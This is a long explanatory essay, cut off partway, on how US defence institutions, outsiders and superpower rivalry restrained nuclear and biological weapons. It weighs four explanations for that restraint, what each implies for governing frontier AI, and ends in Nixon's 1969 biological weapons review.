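# How US defence institutions restrained nuclear, biological and cyber weapons, and what carries over to AI

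## What stability means and which US institutions were responsible for it

Since 1945 the United States has built nuclear weapons, biological weapons (which it renounced in 1969) and tools for attacking computer networks, while parts of its government have worked to prevent their use. They fitted nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming the weapon without authorisation. They also paid for instruments that detect foreign nuclear tests, negotiated treaties and set up a direct line to Moscow. The Department of Defense was involved in nearly all of this, but scholars disagree about how much of the resulting restraint it produced, how much it resisted and how much happened without its influence. This disagreement now has practical importance because people who want limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) often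 look to the nuclear record for a precedent.

The terms "arms control" and "strategic stability" recur throughout that record. A small circle of American strategists gave both their modern meanings around 1960, which are not quite what a newcomer would guess.

### Arms control

Arms control is cooperation between rivals to limit weapons or their use, by treaty or informally. The standard statement of the idea is *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), in which the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin presented arms control as an extension of military strategy. They observed, in a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), that enemies have some interests in common. Both may want to avoid a war, both pay for the arms competition and run its risks, and both would want to limit the violence if war came anyway.

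This differs from disarmament, which aims at having few weapons or none. Schelling and Halperin named no end point. They allowed that arms control might call for more of certain weapons, and that a country might practise it through unilateral steps or tacit understandings, as Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) recounts. Robert Bowie, writing in the same period, limited the term to agreements among several powers. A lock that the United States unilaterally puts on its own warheads can therefore count as arms control under Schelling and Halperin's definition but not under Bowie's.

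Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, argued that none of this requires trust. Pretending to trust the other side may even hinder a bargain by hiding the common interest that makes it possible. His example was the pause in nuclear testing then under way. The two governments had signed nothing and had no inspection rights, so verification (checking that the other side complies) was weak. Each held back largely because it expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. Schelling considered this genuine arms control. He hoped the approach might eventually win over the military services, because it offered them a better military posture instead of asking them to give one up.

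He was less optimistic about the analysis it would take. It is often hard to tell whether a given weapon makes war more or less likely, and the answer can go out of date within a year. For example, a satellite that both sides welcome as a source of warning may turn out to be good for finding targets.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race to build more or newer weapons (arms-race stability).

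Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, credits Schelling's *Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the first long account of crisis stability. Suppose two nuclear powers are in a severe crisis, and each could destroy many of the other's weapons by attacking first. Each knows that it could lose most of its force if it waits, and that the other side knows it faces the same risk. Schelling called the result the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", and it could lead to war even if neither government wanted one.

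Acton adds that the same fear also drives arms races, but more slowly. A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack can fire them within minutes, raise their alert level within hours or days, move them within months, or build more over years. In August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast, the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them. Early in 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that Washington had examined a plan for a first strike the previous summer. Acton thinks this is partly why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba.

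Both ideas entered US-Soviet diplomacy. In the preamble to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, quoted in Russia in Global Affairs, the two countries reasoned that limiting missile defences would help curb the arms race and lower the risk of nuclear war. In a 1990 joint statement, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, they pledged to seek agreements that would make their forces more survivable and remove incentives for a nuclear first strike. Schelling, however, was complaining by 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" and was no longer aimed at stability, according to the historian James Cameron.

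Analysts still disagree about what stability should cover. Some count any incentive to use nuclear weapons first as an instability. Acton counts only the fear that the other side is about to use them, so on his definition a country that fires a nuclear weapon to avoid losing a conventional war has not shown crisis instability. Albert Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse objected in 1988 that states seldom go to war simply because they misread an opponent's intention to attack. Acton concedes that the main causes of war are political, but answers that crisis stability was only ever about one path to it. That is a fair answer, but it limits what stability can explain. Stability in this sense can help explain why a crisis did not become a nuclear war. It cannot explain why Washington and Moscow had so few crises of that kind, so survivable missiles cannot be credited with making them rare.

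### A worked example

Take two countries with 100 missiles each, all in underground silos, and no submarines or bombers. One warhead destroys a silo with probability 0.8.

If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who wants to disarm the other side must fire all 100 of its missiles, one at each silo. Each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target, so on average 100 × 0.2 = 20 of the victim's missiles survive, and the attacker has none left. A smaller attack also leaves the attacker with fewer missiles than the victim, because each missile it fires destroys an average of only 0.8 missiles.

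If every missile instead carries ten warheads, the attacker can fire 20 missiles and aim two warheads at each of the victim's 100 silos. A silo survives both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the victim keeps about 4 missiles while the attacker still has 80. Each missile the attacker fires destroys 4.8 of the victim's on average.

| Warheads per missile | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
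|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 20 |
| Ten | 80 | about 4 |

A leader who has come to believe that war is probably a day away has to compare striking first with being struck first. If each missile carries one warhead, striking first leaves that leader with no missiles against the enemy's 20, while being struck first leaves 20 against none, so it is better to wait. If each missile carries ten warheads, striking first leaves 80 against 4, and being struck first leaves 4 against 80. The other leader faces the same choice, so both now have a strong reason to strike first, even though the number of missiles is the same and neither country has grown more hostile. This incentive matters once war seems likely anyway. In quiet times attack is still unattractive, because the victim's 4 surviving missiles carry 40 warheads and could destroy 40 cities.

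Under the same assumptions, the two countries would end up in an arms race. For 20 missiles to survive again, a country with ten-warhead missiles would need 500 of them (500 × 0.04 = 20), and its rival would have to use all 1,000 of its warheads to attack them. But the rival would see 5,000 warheads facing its own 100 silos and would be unlikely to see them as defensive.

The United States began deploying missiles with several warheads each in 1970. The Soviet Union followed with its own, which included 308 heavy missiles carrying ten warheads each. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010) reports a Western estimate that these heavy missiles could destroy 65 to 80 percent of US missile silos, at two warheads per silo, with more than 1,000 warheads left over. In 2010 the Department of Defense announced that its silo missiles would go back to one warhead each, saying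 this would reduce the incentive for either side to strike first.

The example leaves out submarines, which can reverse its result. Miles (2023), in *Implications of China's Nuclear Expansion for Strategic Stability*, divides the number of warheads on a target by the number of attacking warheads needed to destroy it. This ratio is five in the ten-warhead case above. When it exceeds one and every weapon is vulnerable, a disarming strike is possible. But Miles finds that once each side has enough warheads hidden at sea, putting many warheads in each silo helps stability, because a rival who insists on targeting the silos needs fewer warheads to do so and keeps more for retaliation.

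Miles models three equal powers, each of which needs a third of its force to inflict unacceptable damage on the other two. The share of each force that must be survivable is 56 percent if one attacking warhead can destroy two on the ground, and nearly 80 percent if the silos are hardened and hold single warheads. Excluding bombers, submarines carry about 70 percent of deployed US warheads, but with half the submarines in port, less than 40 percent of those deployed warheads are safe on an ordinary day. The conclusion depends on the model's assumption that submarines at sea are perfectly safe.

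Acton holds that survivable forces did more for crisis stability in the Cold War than anything else, and that governments first chose to build them unilaterally. If he is right, whoever decided which weapons the United States bought bears much of the responsibility for how stable or unstable the Cold War was.

### The institutions and their interests

No single body made those decisions. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, the department's civilian leadership, weighs the services' programmes against one another and sets their budgets, so it has a reason to ask how many weapons are enough. It did not always favour restraint. John Foster, the office's research director in the 1960s, said the United States turned to multiple warheads because it had more targets than missiles, according to CSIS's *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs*.

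The Joint Chiefs of Staff are the senior officers of the armed services, who advise the president and the defence secretary. Much of their influence over arms control comes from the Senate, where a treaty needs two thirds of the votes and members want to know whether the chiefs find it acceptable. The chiefs can therefore ask for something in return for their support, as they did over the 1963 test ban.

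The services behind them each have their own weapons to protect. The Air Force has the bombers and silo missiles, and the Navy has the missile submarines. The Army worked on missile defence and, until 1969, ran the biological weapons programme. A treaty that bans or caps one of these takes money and a mission away from the service responsible for it. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the military also has a professional preference for surprise and for decisive results early in a conflict, which adds to the pressure to strike first in a crisis.

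Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to put the design and production of nuclear warheads under separate, civilian control. The commission's laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore designed the warheads, and Sandia engineered the non-nuclear parts, including the locks. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, and the laboratories now belong to the Department of Energy. The laboratories had an obvious stake in new designs and in testing, but they also employed many of the people who could invent a safety device or judge whether compliance with a treaty could be checked. The two kinds of work went on side by side. For example, Kunsman and Lawson (2001) wrote *A Primer on U.S. Strategic Nuclear Policy* at Sandia, where Kunsman worked in the department for arms control studies and Lawson in the department for strategic weapons studies.

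The United States created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite. The agency pays for research and operates no weapons, so it could fund the detection of nuclear tests without putting a mission of its own at risk.

The National Security Agency, founded in 1952 and also part of the Department of Defense, intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. These tasks can conflict over software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can exploit and vendors can fix once told about them. A vulnerability is useful for interception only while it remains unfixed, but protection requires fixing it. Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, started work in 2010 under the same chief as the agency.

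The State Department leads negotiations with foreign governments and has to weigh arms control against everything else it wants from them. Only the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress created in 1961, worked solely on arms control. It had no weapons and a small budget, and it depended heavily on the president's interest. The State Department absorbed it in 1999. What histories describe as "the Pentagon's" position on a treaty was usually the outcome of an argument among several of these bodies.

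### The name "Department of War"

The department's name is currently in dispute. In 1947 Congress brought the services together in a National Military Establishment, and the War Department became the Department of the Army. Two years later Congress renamed the National Military Establishment the Department of Defense. According to the House Republican Policy Committee, it did so because the initials NME sounded like "enemy".

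The department's legal name is still "Department of Defense", though its leaders prefer "Department of War". On 5 September 2025 President Donald Trump authorised the latter as a secondary title for use in correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and non-statutory documents. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), the statutory name remains in control until the law changes. Congress has come close to changing it. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defence bill containing the new name, according to Straight Arrow's *Congress moves closer to renaming the Pentagon the Department of War*, and the House passed its own version on 22 July 2026, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). Senate leaders were still negotiating over the annual defence bill on 3 December, according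 to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026).

### Timeline

- **1 August 1946:** President Truman signs the act creating the Atomic Energy Commission.
- **6 June 1962:** President Kennedy orders permissive action links for US nuclear weapons in NATO.
- **20 June 1963:** Washington and Moscow agree to set up a hotline.
- **5 August 1963:** The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty.
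- **25 November 1969:** President Nixon renounces biological weapons.
- **10 April 1972:** The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature.
- **26 May 1972:** The United States and the Soviet Union sign the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles.
- **1 June 1988:** The treaty eliminating US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles enters into force.
- **31 July 1991:** The two countries sign START I, which cuts their long-range nuclear forces.
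- **21 May 2010:** Cyber Command begins operations.
- **5 February 2026:** New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expires.

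## Four explanations of why the weapons were restrained, and what each implies for AI

Many bodies shared the decisions, so restraint could have come from inside the defence establishment, from outsiders who overruled it, or from the rivalry with Moscow. Each explanation has serious defenders. A fourth group of writers doubts that knowing the cause helps much with AI, because they think the technologies differ too much. Some writers hold parts of two views, but the views lead to quite different advice.

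### Defence institutions learned to restrain what they built

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017) at Harvard for the director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They examined how the US government had handled nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber operations and biotechnology. They assumed that a government cannot keep a militarily useful technology out of its own forces for long, but can make it safer while exploiting it. They found that, across the four cases, safety improved when the government made a formal organisation responsible for it and gave that organisation money, skilled staff and enough authority to win bureaucratic fights.

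They set three goals for AI: to preserve American technological leadership, to support peaceful use and to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The goals can conflict, since a country hurrying to stay ahead may skimp on safety. Allen and Chan thought the government had to pursue all three anyway, and they drew five lessons from the earlier cases:

1. Radical changes in technology lead governments to consider radical policies. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority.
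2. Arms races are sometimes unavoidable, but governments can manage them. The great powers signed a ban on military aircraft in 1899 and let it lapse five years later. Allen told Simonite (2017) that some technologies "are so powerful as to be irresistible", and that militaries had reached this conclusion about AI.
3. Government must both promote and restrain commerce. Britain let Rolls-Royce sell jet engines to the Soviet Union in 1946, and by late 1950 Soviet-built fighters with copies of those engines were attacking American aircraft over Korea.
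4. Government must set formal goals for safety and pay for them.
5. The national interest changes with the technology. As biological weapons became cheaper and simpler to make, the United States had more to gain from renouncing them, as it did in 1969.

The best argument for this view is that restraint takes technical work, such as designing a lock that does not jam or an instrument that can tell an explosion from an earthquake. For most of the Cold War, the people with the money and security clearances to do this work were at the Department of Defense or the weapons laboratories. Allen and Chan wanted similar work on AI. They advised the department and the intelligence agencies to set up AI safety organisations, and DARPA to fund research on systems that fail safely. They also wanted officials to study which uses of AI the United States should try to restrict by treaty.

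Allen and Chan's forecasts about what governments would want have done well. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a programme to race for advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. A few months later the energy secretary spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In December 2025 the Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, a set of AI tools for its employees. Allen and Chan also urged heavy spending on "counter-AI", ways to defeat an opponent's AI and protect one's own. That concern has lasted. An article in Foreign Affairs recommends that humans keep control of nuclear early warning until engineers can prevent AI errors and spoofing.

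There is less evidence of limits on AI. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), but this is a political statement about one use of AI. When the government created an institute to test frontier models in 2023, it put the institute in the Commerce Department. Firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models that year and governments produced two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024).

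Allen and Chan's central claim is that a well-funded safety body with real authority inside the defence establishment would make AI safer. Nobody has yet tested this on frontier AI. Allen and Chan correctly predicted military demand, but that does not support the claim, because critics of the military would have predicted the same demand.

### Outsiders imposed restraint on the military

The journalist Eric Schlosser starts from the incentives of the people in charge of the weapons. His *Command and Control* (2013) describes a dilemma that weapons engineers call "always/never". A nuclear weapon should always explode when the president orders it to and never otherwise. These aims conflict because every device that blocks an accidental explosion is another part that could fail in wartime. Officers who had to be ready for war cared more about "always".

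Schlosser builds the book around an accident near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. An airman dropped a socket, which fell down the silo and pierced the fuel tank of a Titan II missile. Hours later the missile exploded, killing another airman and throwing the warhead out of the silo. In Schlosser's history, safety improved largely because a few engineers, civilian officials and members of Congress kept pressing for it, often for years and against resistance from the services. The coded locks of 1962 are one of his examples.

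The most persistent reformer in Schlosser's account, however, was Bob Peurifoy, who spent his career at Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories. Peurifoy was outside the armed services but part of the system that built the bombs, so Allen and Chan could cite him as evidence for their view as easily as Schlosser does for his. The two explanations therefore differ partly over who counts as part of the defence establishment.

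The political scientist Matthew Evangelista looks at people much further from the weapons. His *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is about scientists and physicians from both sides of the Cold War who met, for example, at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. Western scientists made the case to Soviet colleagues for a test ban and later for limits on missile defence. Some of those colleagues could take the arguments to the Soviet leadership. Evangelista partly credits these contacts with the halt in nuclear testing that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began in 1985. In 1986 American seismologists from a private group set up instruments near the main Soviet test site, showing that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own territory.

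Evangelista also explains when such efforts succeed. The Soviet system offered outsiders few ways in, but a leader they persuaded could impose the decision. In the United States, outsiders could easily get a hearing but had difficulty assembling a winning coalition. As Gorbachev opened up Soviet politics, more people gained influence, including officers who opposed his concessions. Much of this evidence concerns the Soviet military, though. The Reagan administration refused to join the testing halt, and the Soviet Union ended it in early 1987.

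The better evidence on American restraint comes from Congress and the public. Fear of radioactive fallout helped put a test ban on the agenda in the 1950s. Congress voted in 1992 to suspend US nuclear tests, over the objections of George H. W. Bush's administration. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that popular opposition also helped make American leaders regard using nuclear weapons as unacceptable, even against enemies who could not retaliate in kind.

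The scientists' record is mixed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI. One of them is Katja Grace's study of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who tried to keep fission research secret before the war, which concludes that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Hatz also reports Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's finding that ideas that would normally have seemed naive got a serious hearing between 1944 and 1951 because of the shock of the bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr took his case for international control to Churchill and Roosevelt, but neither adopted it. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Strange Stability* (2026), a Foreign Affairs review of a recent history of Cold War scientists also found that they had less influence on nuclear decisions than people commonly believe.

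For AI, this view implies that nobody should expect a defence department to limit a weapon it values unless someone with power over it insists. People who hold it would work on legislation, public campaigns and contacts between American and Chinese researchers. But outside pressure usually needs an event to prompt it. Hiroshima and fallout prompted the nuclear campaigns, and AI has so far had nothing comparable.

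### Rivals restrain weapons when it is to their advantage

Both explanations so far assume that someone has to champion restraint. John Maurer, a historian of strategy, thinks governments often had a simpler motive, which was to gain an advantage. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), he separates three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage. He argues that scholars have written a lot about the first two and neglected the third, although it mattered a great deal to the officials who negotiated the agreements.

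Maurer's main case is the agreements of 1972. In 1969 the Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly, while Congress was reluctant to pay for a matching American build-up. In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), Maurer uses the Nixon administration's records to show that it hoped to limit missile numbers, where Moscow was gaining, while remaining free to compete in accuracy and other areas where the United States was ahead.

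Both sides can have reason to sign such a deal, even though one side's advantage is the other's loss, because they can value different things or disagree about which weapons will matter in ten years. They can also share an advantage over everyone else. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that the two superpowers in effect colluded to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) resulted from this.

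The examples in a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, published in Russian by Minval Politika as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, support this account, perhaps more than intended, since the essay uses them to question the nuclear analogy altogether. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their early weapons programmes under heavy pressure from the United States, which offered alliance guarantees and market access and threatened to withdraw military support. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb would cost too much. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted one badly enough to withstand the pressure, and all four built one.

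Other realists are more pessimistic. Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control fails when it matters most, because the rivals who most need an agreement are too hostile to reach one. Recent events fit his argument. New START has expired, and *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes the United States, China and Russia as all seeking to modernise their arsenals.

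The usual model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that in each round, each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each side should race.

Now suppose that each round is followed by another with probability *p*, and that each side holds back only until the other races. Holding back has an expected total value of 3/(1 − *p*). Racing is worth 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore worth at least as much as racing if *p* is at least one half. Rivals who expect to face each other for a long time can restrain themselves without trust, much as Schelling hoped.

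The result depends on having later rounds in which to punish a cheat. A country that secretly built 100 extra missiles in 1975 gained an edge for a few years at most. If a country that raced ahead in AI could make its lead permanent and dominate its rival, the rival would never get to respond, and both sides would reason as they would in a single round. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which describes a contest of this kind.

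Kluth thinks the AI race looks more like Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and both lose if neither swerves. He finds that more frightening, because neither driver fully controls the outcome. But Chicken also gives each side a selfish reason to stop if it expects the other to race. If each side loses 10 points when both race, instead of gaining 1, a side that is sure its rival will race does better to stop and get 0. Restraint then depends largely on whether leaders believe that an uncontrolled race could destroy the winner too.

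For AI, this view implies that the offer matters more than the institution. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, compare the Baruch Plan of 1946 with the NPT. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, as an attempt to lock in US dominance. The NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Boudreaux's group expects no broad agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean. Some strategists would create the mutual vulnerability now missing in AI by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects.

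One weakness of the advantage view is that it can explain almost any decision after the fact. Whether a government signed or refused, one can say it did what it thought was to its advantage. Maurer avoids this problem where he can show from the archives what officials expected before they signed. Accounts that infer the motive from the result are much less convincing.

### AI differs too much for the precedents to guide it

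Writers in the fourth group argue that nuclear restraint worked less well than its admirers think, and that AI would be harder to restrain in any case.

The Foreign Affairs essay argues for the first explanation at length, describing the nuclear order as dependent on pressure, cost and a good deal of luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American planners prepared to invade Cuba without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear presence there. A Soviet submarine nearly used a nuclear torpedo. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons. Anyone who credits treaties and hotlines with eighty years of peace has to explain why nuclear war sometimes came so close.

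The second argument is that the technologies differ. According to Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian summary of the same essay, inspectors can track and account for bomb materials, whereas anyone who has an AI model can copy, transfer and adapt it. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply strip the safeguards from many models by training them a little further. They also see no equivalent in AI of the line between civil and military nuclear work. A country can run power reactors without producing bomb material, but an AI system that helps a chemist design a drug may also help a terrorist make a poison.

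Klyman and Piliero probably overstate that last contrast. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, so the line between civilian and military nuclear technology was never as firm as they suggest. They also concede that AI resembles nuclear weapons in one important way, because training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips, just as making a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium. In 2024 the United States and China had more than two thirds of the world's compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models).

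Gibbons compares the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the head of an AI company, who alone can decide to release a model. The harm from a release would come later, through people who misuse the model. Nuclear history offers little guidance on that, since no government ever sold nuclear weapons to the public. Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning about individuals with too much power. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and similar worries have grown about the heads of AI companies.

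Others think AI is the wrong kind of thing to compare with these weapons because it is a general-purpose technology. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) likened it to electricity or the combustion engine. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects an international agency on the nuclear model for the same reason. The argument is persuasive for AI as a whole but less so for frontier AI, because a rule for the few largest training projects would leave most uses of AI unrestricted, much as a rule for uranium enrichment leaves most of physics unrestricted.

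Comparing AI to nuclear weapons may even do harm. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* warns that treating AI like a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race.

These writers still support limits. Klyman and Piliero want governments to restrict behaviour where they cannot contain the technology. They cite the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space, and a 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal commercial secrets through hacking. They would also require companies to assess the risks of advanced systems before release, as laboratories do for dangerous biological research. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) would start with domestic rules, which they consider more urgent than international frameworks. Gibbons wants to give the US government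 time to deal with the threats.

Hatz accepts most of the differences but disputes the conclusion. The writers she reviewed seldom needed the two technologies to be alike. Some used concepts such as deterrence to describe exactly where competition in AI differs. Others cited the bold early plans for international control to get ambitious ideas considered now. We can also learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI, if we can explain why it would fail. For example, the many critics of an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, pointed out that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material. Their criticism helped turn attention to chips, which inspectors might be able to count.

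This is a good reply, though her sample favours it. She included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so writers who think the history is useless had little chance of being included. Some of the lessons she reports also depend on AI resembling nuclear weapons. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that AI developers should not leave safety work until the end, because secrets would leak and rivals would stay close behind. His argument holds only if AI secrets leak about as fast as atomic ones did.

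Everyone in this debate also has to know what made the original policy work before they can learn from a difference between AI and the weapons. If the NPT worked because of inspections, the difficulty of inspecting software is a serious problem for AI. If it worked mostly because of American pressure on allies, that difficulty matters less, and the important question is whether Washington could apply the same pressure again.

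### The argument among AI safety researchers

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether the military should be involved at all. Those in favour say defence officials who understood the technical risks could help decide when a system is dangerous enough to regulate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to take over the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and welcomed this, partly because he thought companies could not protect their work from Chinese spies.

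Opponents worry that officials would grasp that AI is powerful but miss that it is hard to control. Some are almost as afraid of an AI that faithfully obeys an army as of one that obeys nobody. Also, once Washington shows how much it wants to prevent an AI disaster, rivals can demand concessions in return for their help.

The historical objection is that experts have joined races that did not exist. Many scientists supported the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme. Daniel Ellsberg describes a similar mistake in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). As an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, he believed secret estimates that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By his account, new intelligence in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had four, while the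 United States had about forty.

These cases are a strong reason to check whether a rival is really racing, and to be suspicious when only people with clearances are allowed to see the evidence. They do not show that the scientists of 1939 were unreasonable, because Germany had begun work on fission and nobody outside could know that it would stop.

### Where the explanations disagree about facts

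Much of this disagreement is about values or about the future of AI. But the four views also make different claims about what happened and what is technically possible, and evidence can settle some of these:

- **Who proposed each limit, and who opposed it?** Allen and Chan's account needs defence officials and weapons engineers to have started a good share of the safety devices and bans. Schlosser's needs them to have resisted until someone overruled them.
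- **Did safety measures prevent an accidental nuclear explosion, or was it luck?** If it was mostly luck, the record is a poor model whoever deserves the credit.
- **Did military research on detecting nuclear tests make treaties possible?** Leaders may instead have decided what they wanted and then found the science good enough.
- **Did the agreements reduce what the two sides built?** Maurer would expect the competition to have moved into weapons that the agreements did not cover.
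- **Has the government ever restrained a capability that it kept secret?** Legislators and campaigners can hardly press for limits on something they do not know exists, so restraint of secret cyber tools would count in favour of the institutions themselves.
- **Did hotlines and agreements on military incidents change what happened in a crisis?** If they did, rivals may be able to reduce risks from AI without first agreeing to limit it.
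- **Can inspectors check a limit on AI?** If they can count chips or detect large training projects reliably, the argument from difference loses much of its force.
- **Can a defence department restrain a technology that companies own?** It paid for nuclear weapons and controlled who received them, and it has no such control over frontier AI.

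## Who ended the US biological weapons programme, and why

President Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme in November 1969 after a review of about six months. The government has since declassified much of the debate, and the memos and minutes show who asked for the review, who wanted to keep the weapons and when they gave way. The decision is therefore a good test of whether restraint came from inside or outside the defence establishment.

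The programme dated from the Second World War. The Army ran it, with a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). At Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, it made agents to kill people, make them temporarily ill or destroy crops. When Nixon cancelled the programme, it had finally produced usable weapons after 25 years of effort, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

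The programme was small, though. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the cost of agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year. No service depended on the programme for its main mission in the way the Air Force depended on bombers.

### An outcry about chemical weapons

In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway after an Army aircraft sprayed nerve agent in a test. The next year the public learned that the Army planned to send about 809 railway carloads of obsolete poison gas across the country and sink them in the Atlantic. It had already secretly dumped other chemical weapons at sea. Time's *The Dilemma of Chemical Warfare* reported that critics in Congress stopped the new shipment. In July 1969 the press revealed that nerve agent had leaked at an American base on Okinawa, whose inhabitants had not known that the United States stored it there.

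American forces were also using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Most members of the United Nations held that this broke the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The United States had not yet ratified it. *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* (Wright, 1990) describes how the protest reached Congress. Thousands of scientists petitioned President Lyndon Johnson in 1967. In the summer of 1969 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to remove $16 million for offensive chemical and biological research, and in August senators added restrictions on open-air tests and on buying delivery systems. The Senate voted 91 to 0 for controls on testing, transport and storage, according to a Kirkus Reviews (1969) review of a book by Representative Richard McCarthy, a leading critic of the programme.

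Britain, meanwhile, put a draft treaty before the disarmament conference in Geneva that would ban biological weapons alone.

Apart from the British draft, nearly all of this concerned chemical weapons. Nerve agent killed the sheep and leaked on Okinawa, and the trains were to carry gas. Yet Nixon kept the chemical weapons and gave up the biological ones. Protest can explain why the government reviewed its policy in 1969, but it cannot by itself explain why Nixon made that choice.

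### Laird's review

Melvin Laird became defence secretary in January 1969 after sixteen years in the House of Representatives. On 30 April he asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for an immediate National Security Council review of chemical and biological weapons. According to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), Laird expected criticism of the programmes to grow. Morton Halperin, Schelling's co-author on arms control, had joined Kissinger's staff and also urged an early study. Kissinger told Nixon that policy was uncertain and public concern was rising. On 28 May Kissinger ordered the departments to set out the threat, the uses of the weapons and the alternatives to current policy (Kissinger, 1969, *National Security Study Memorandum 59*).

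Laird wrote his request before the news from Okinawa, the Senate votes and the British draft, so none of them can have prompted it. The dead sheep and the criticism that followed could have prompted it, and Laird knew Congress well enough to guess what it would do.

Scientists outside the Pentagon opposed the weapons early on. The President's Science Advisory Committee finished a study that summer and recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stockpile. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a former colleague of Kissinger, sent him papers arguing that the weapons were risky and of little use. But one outside group wanted a comprehensive study and public debate before the administration announced a position, according to a letter to Kissinger dated 25 August in the Meselson Archive (1969).

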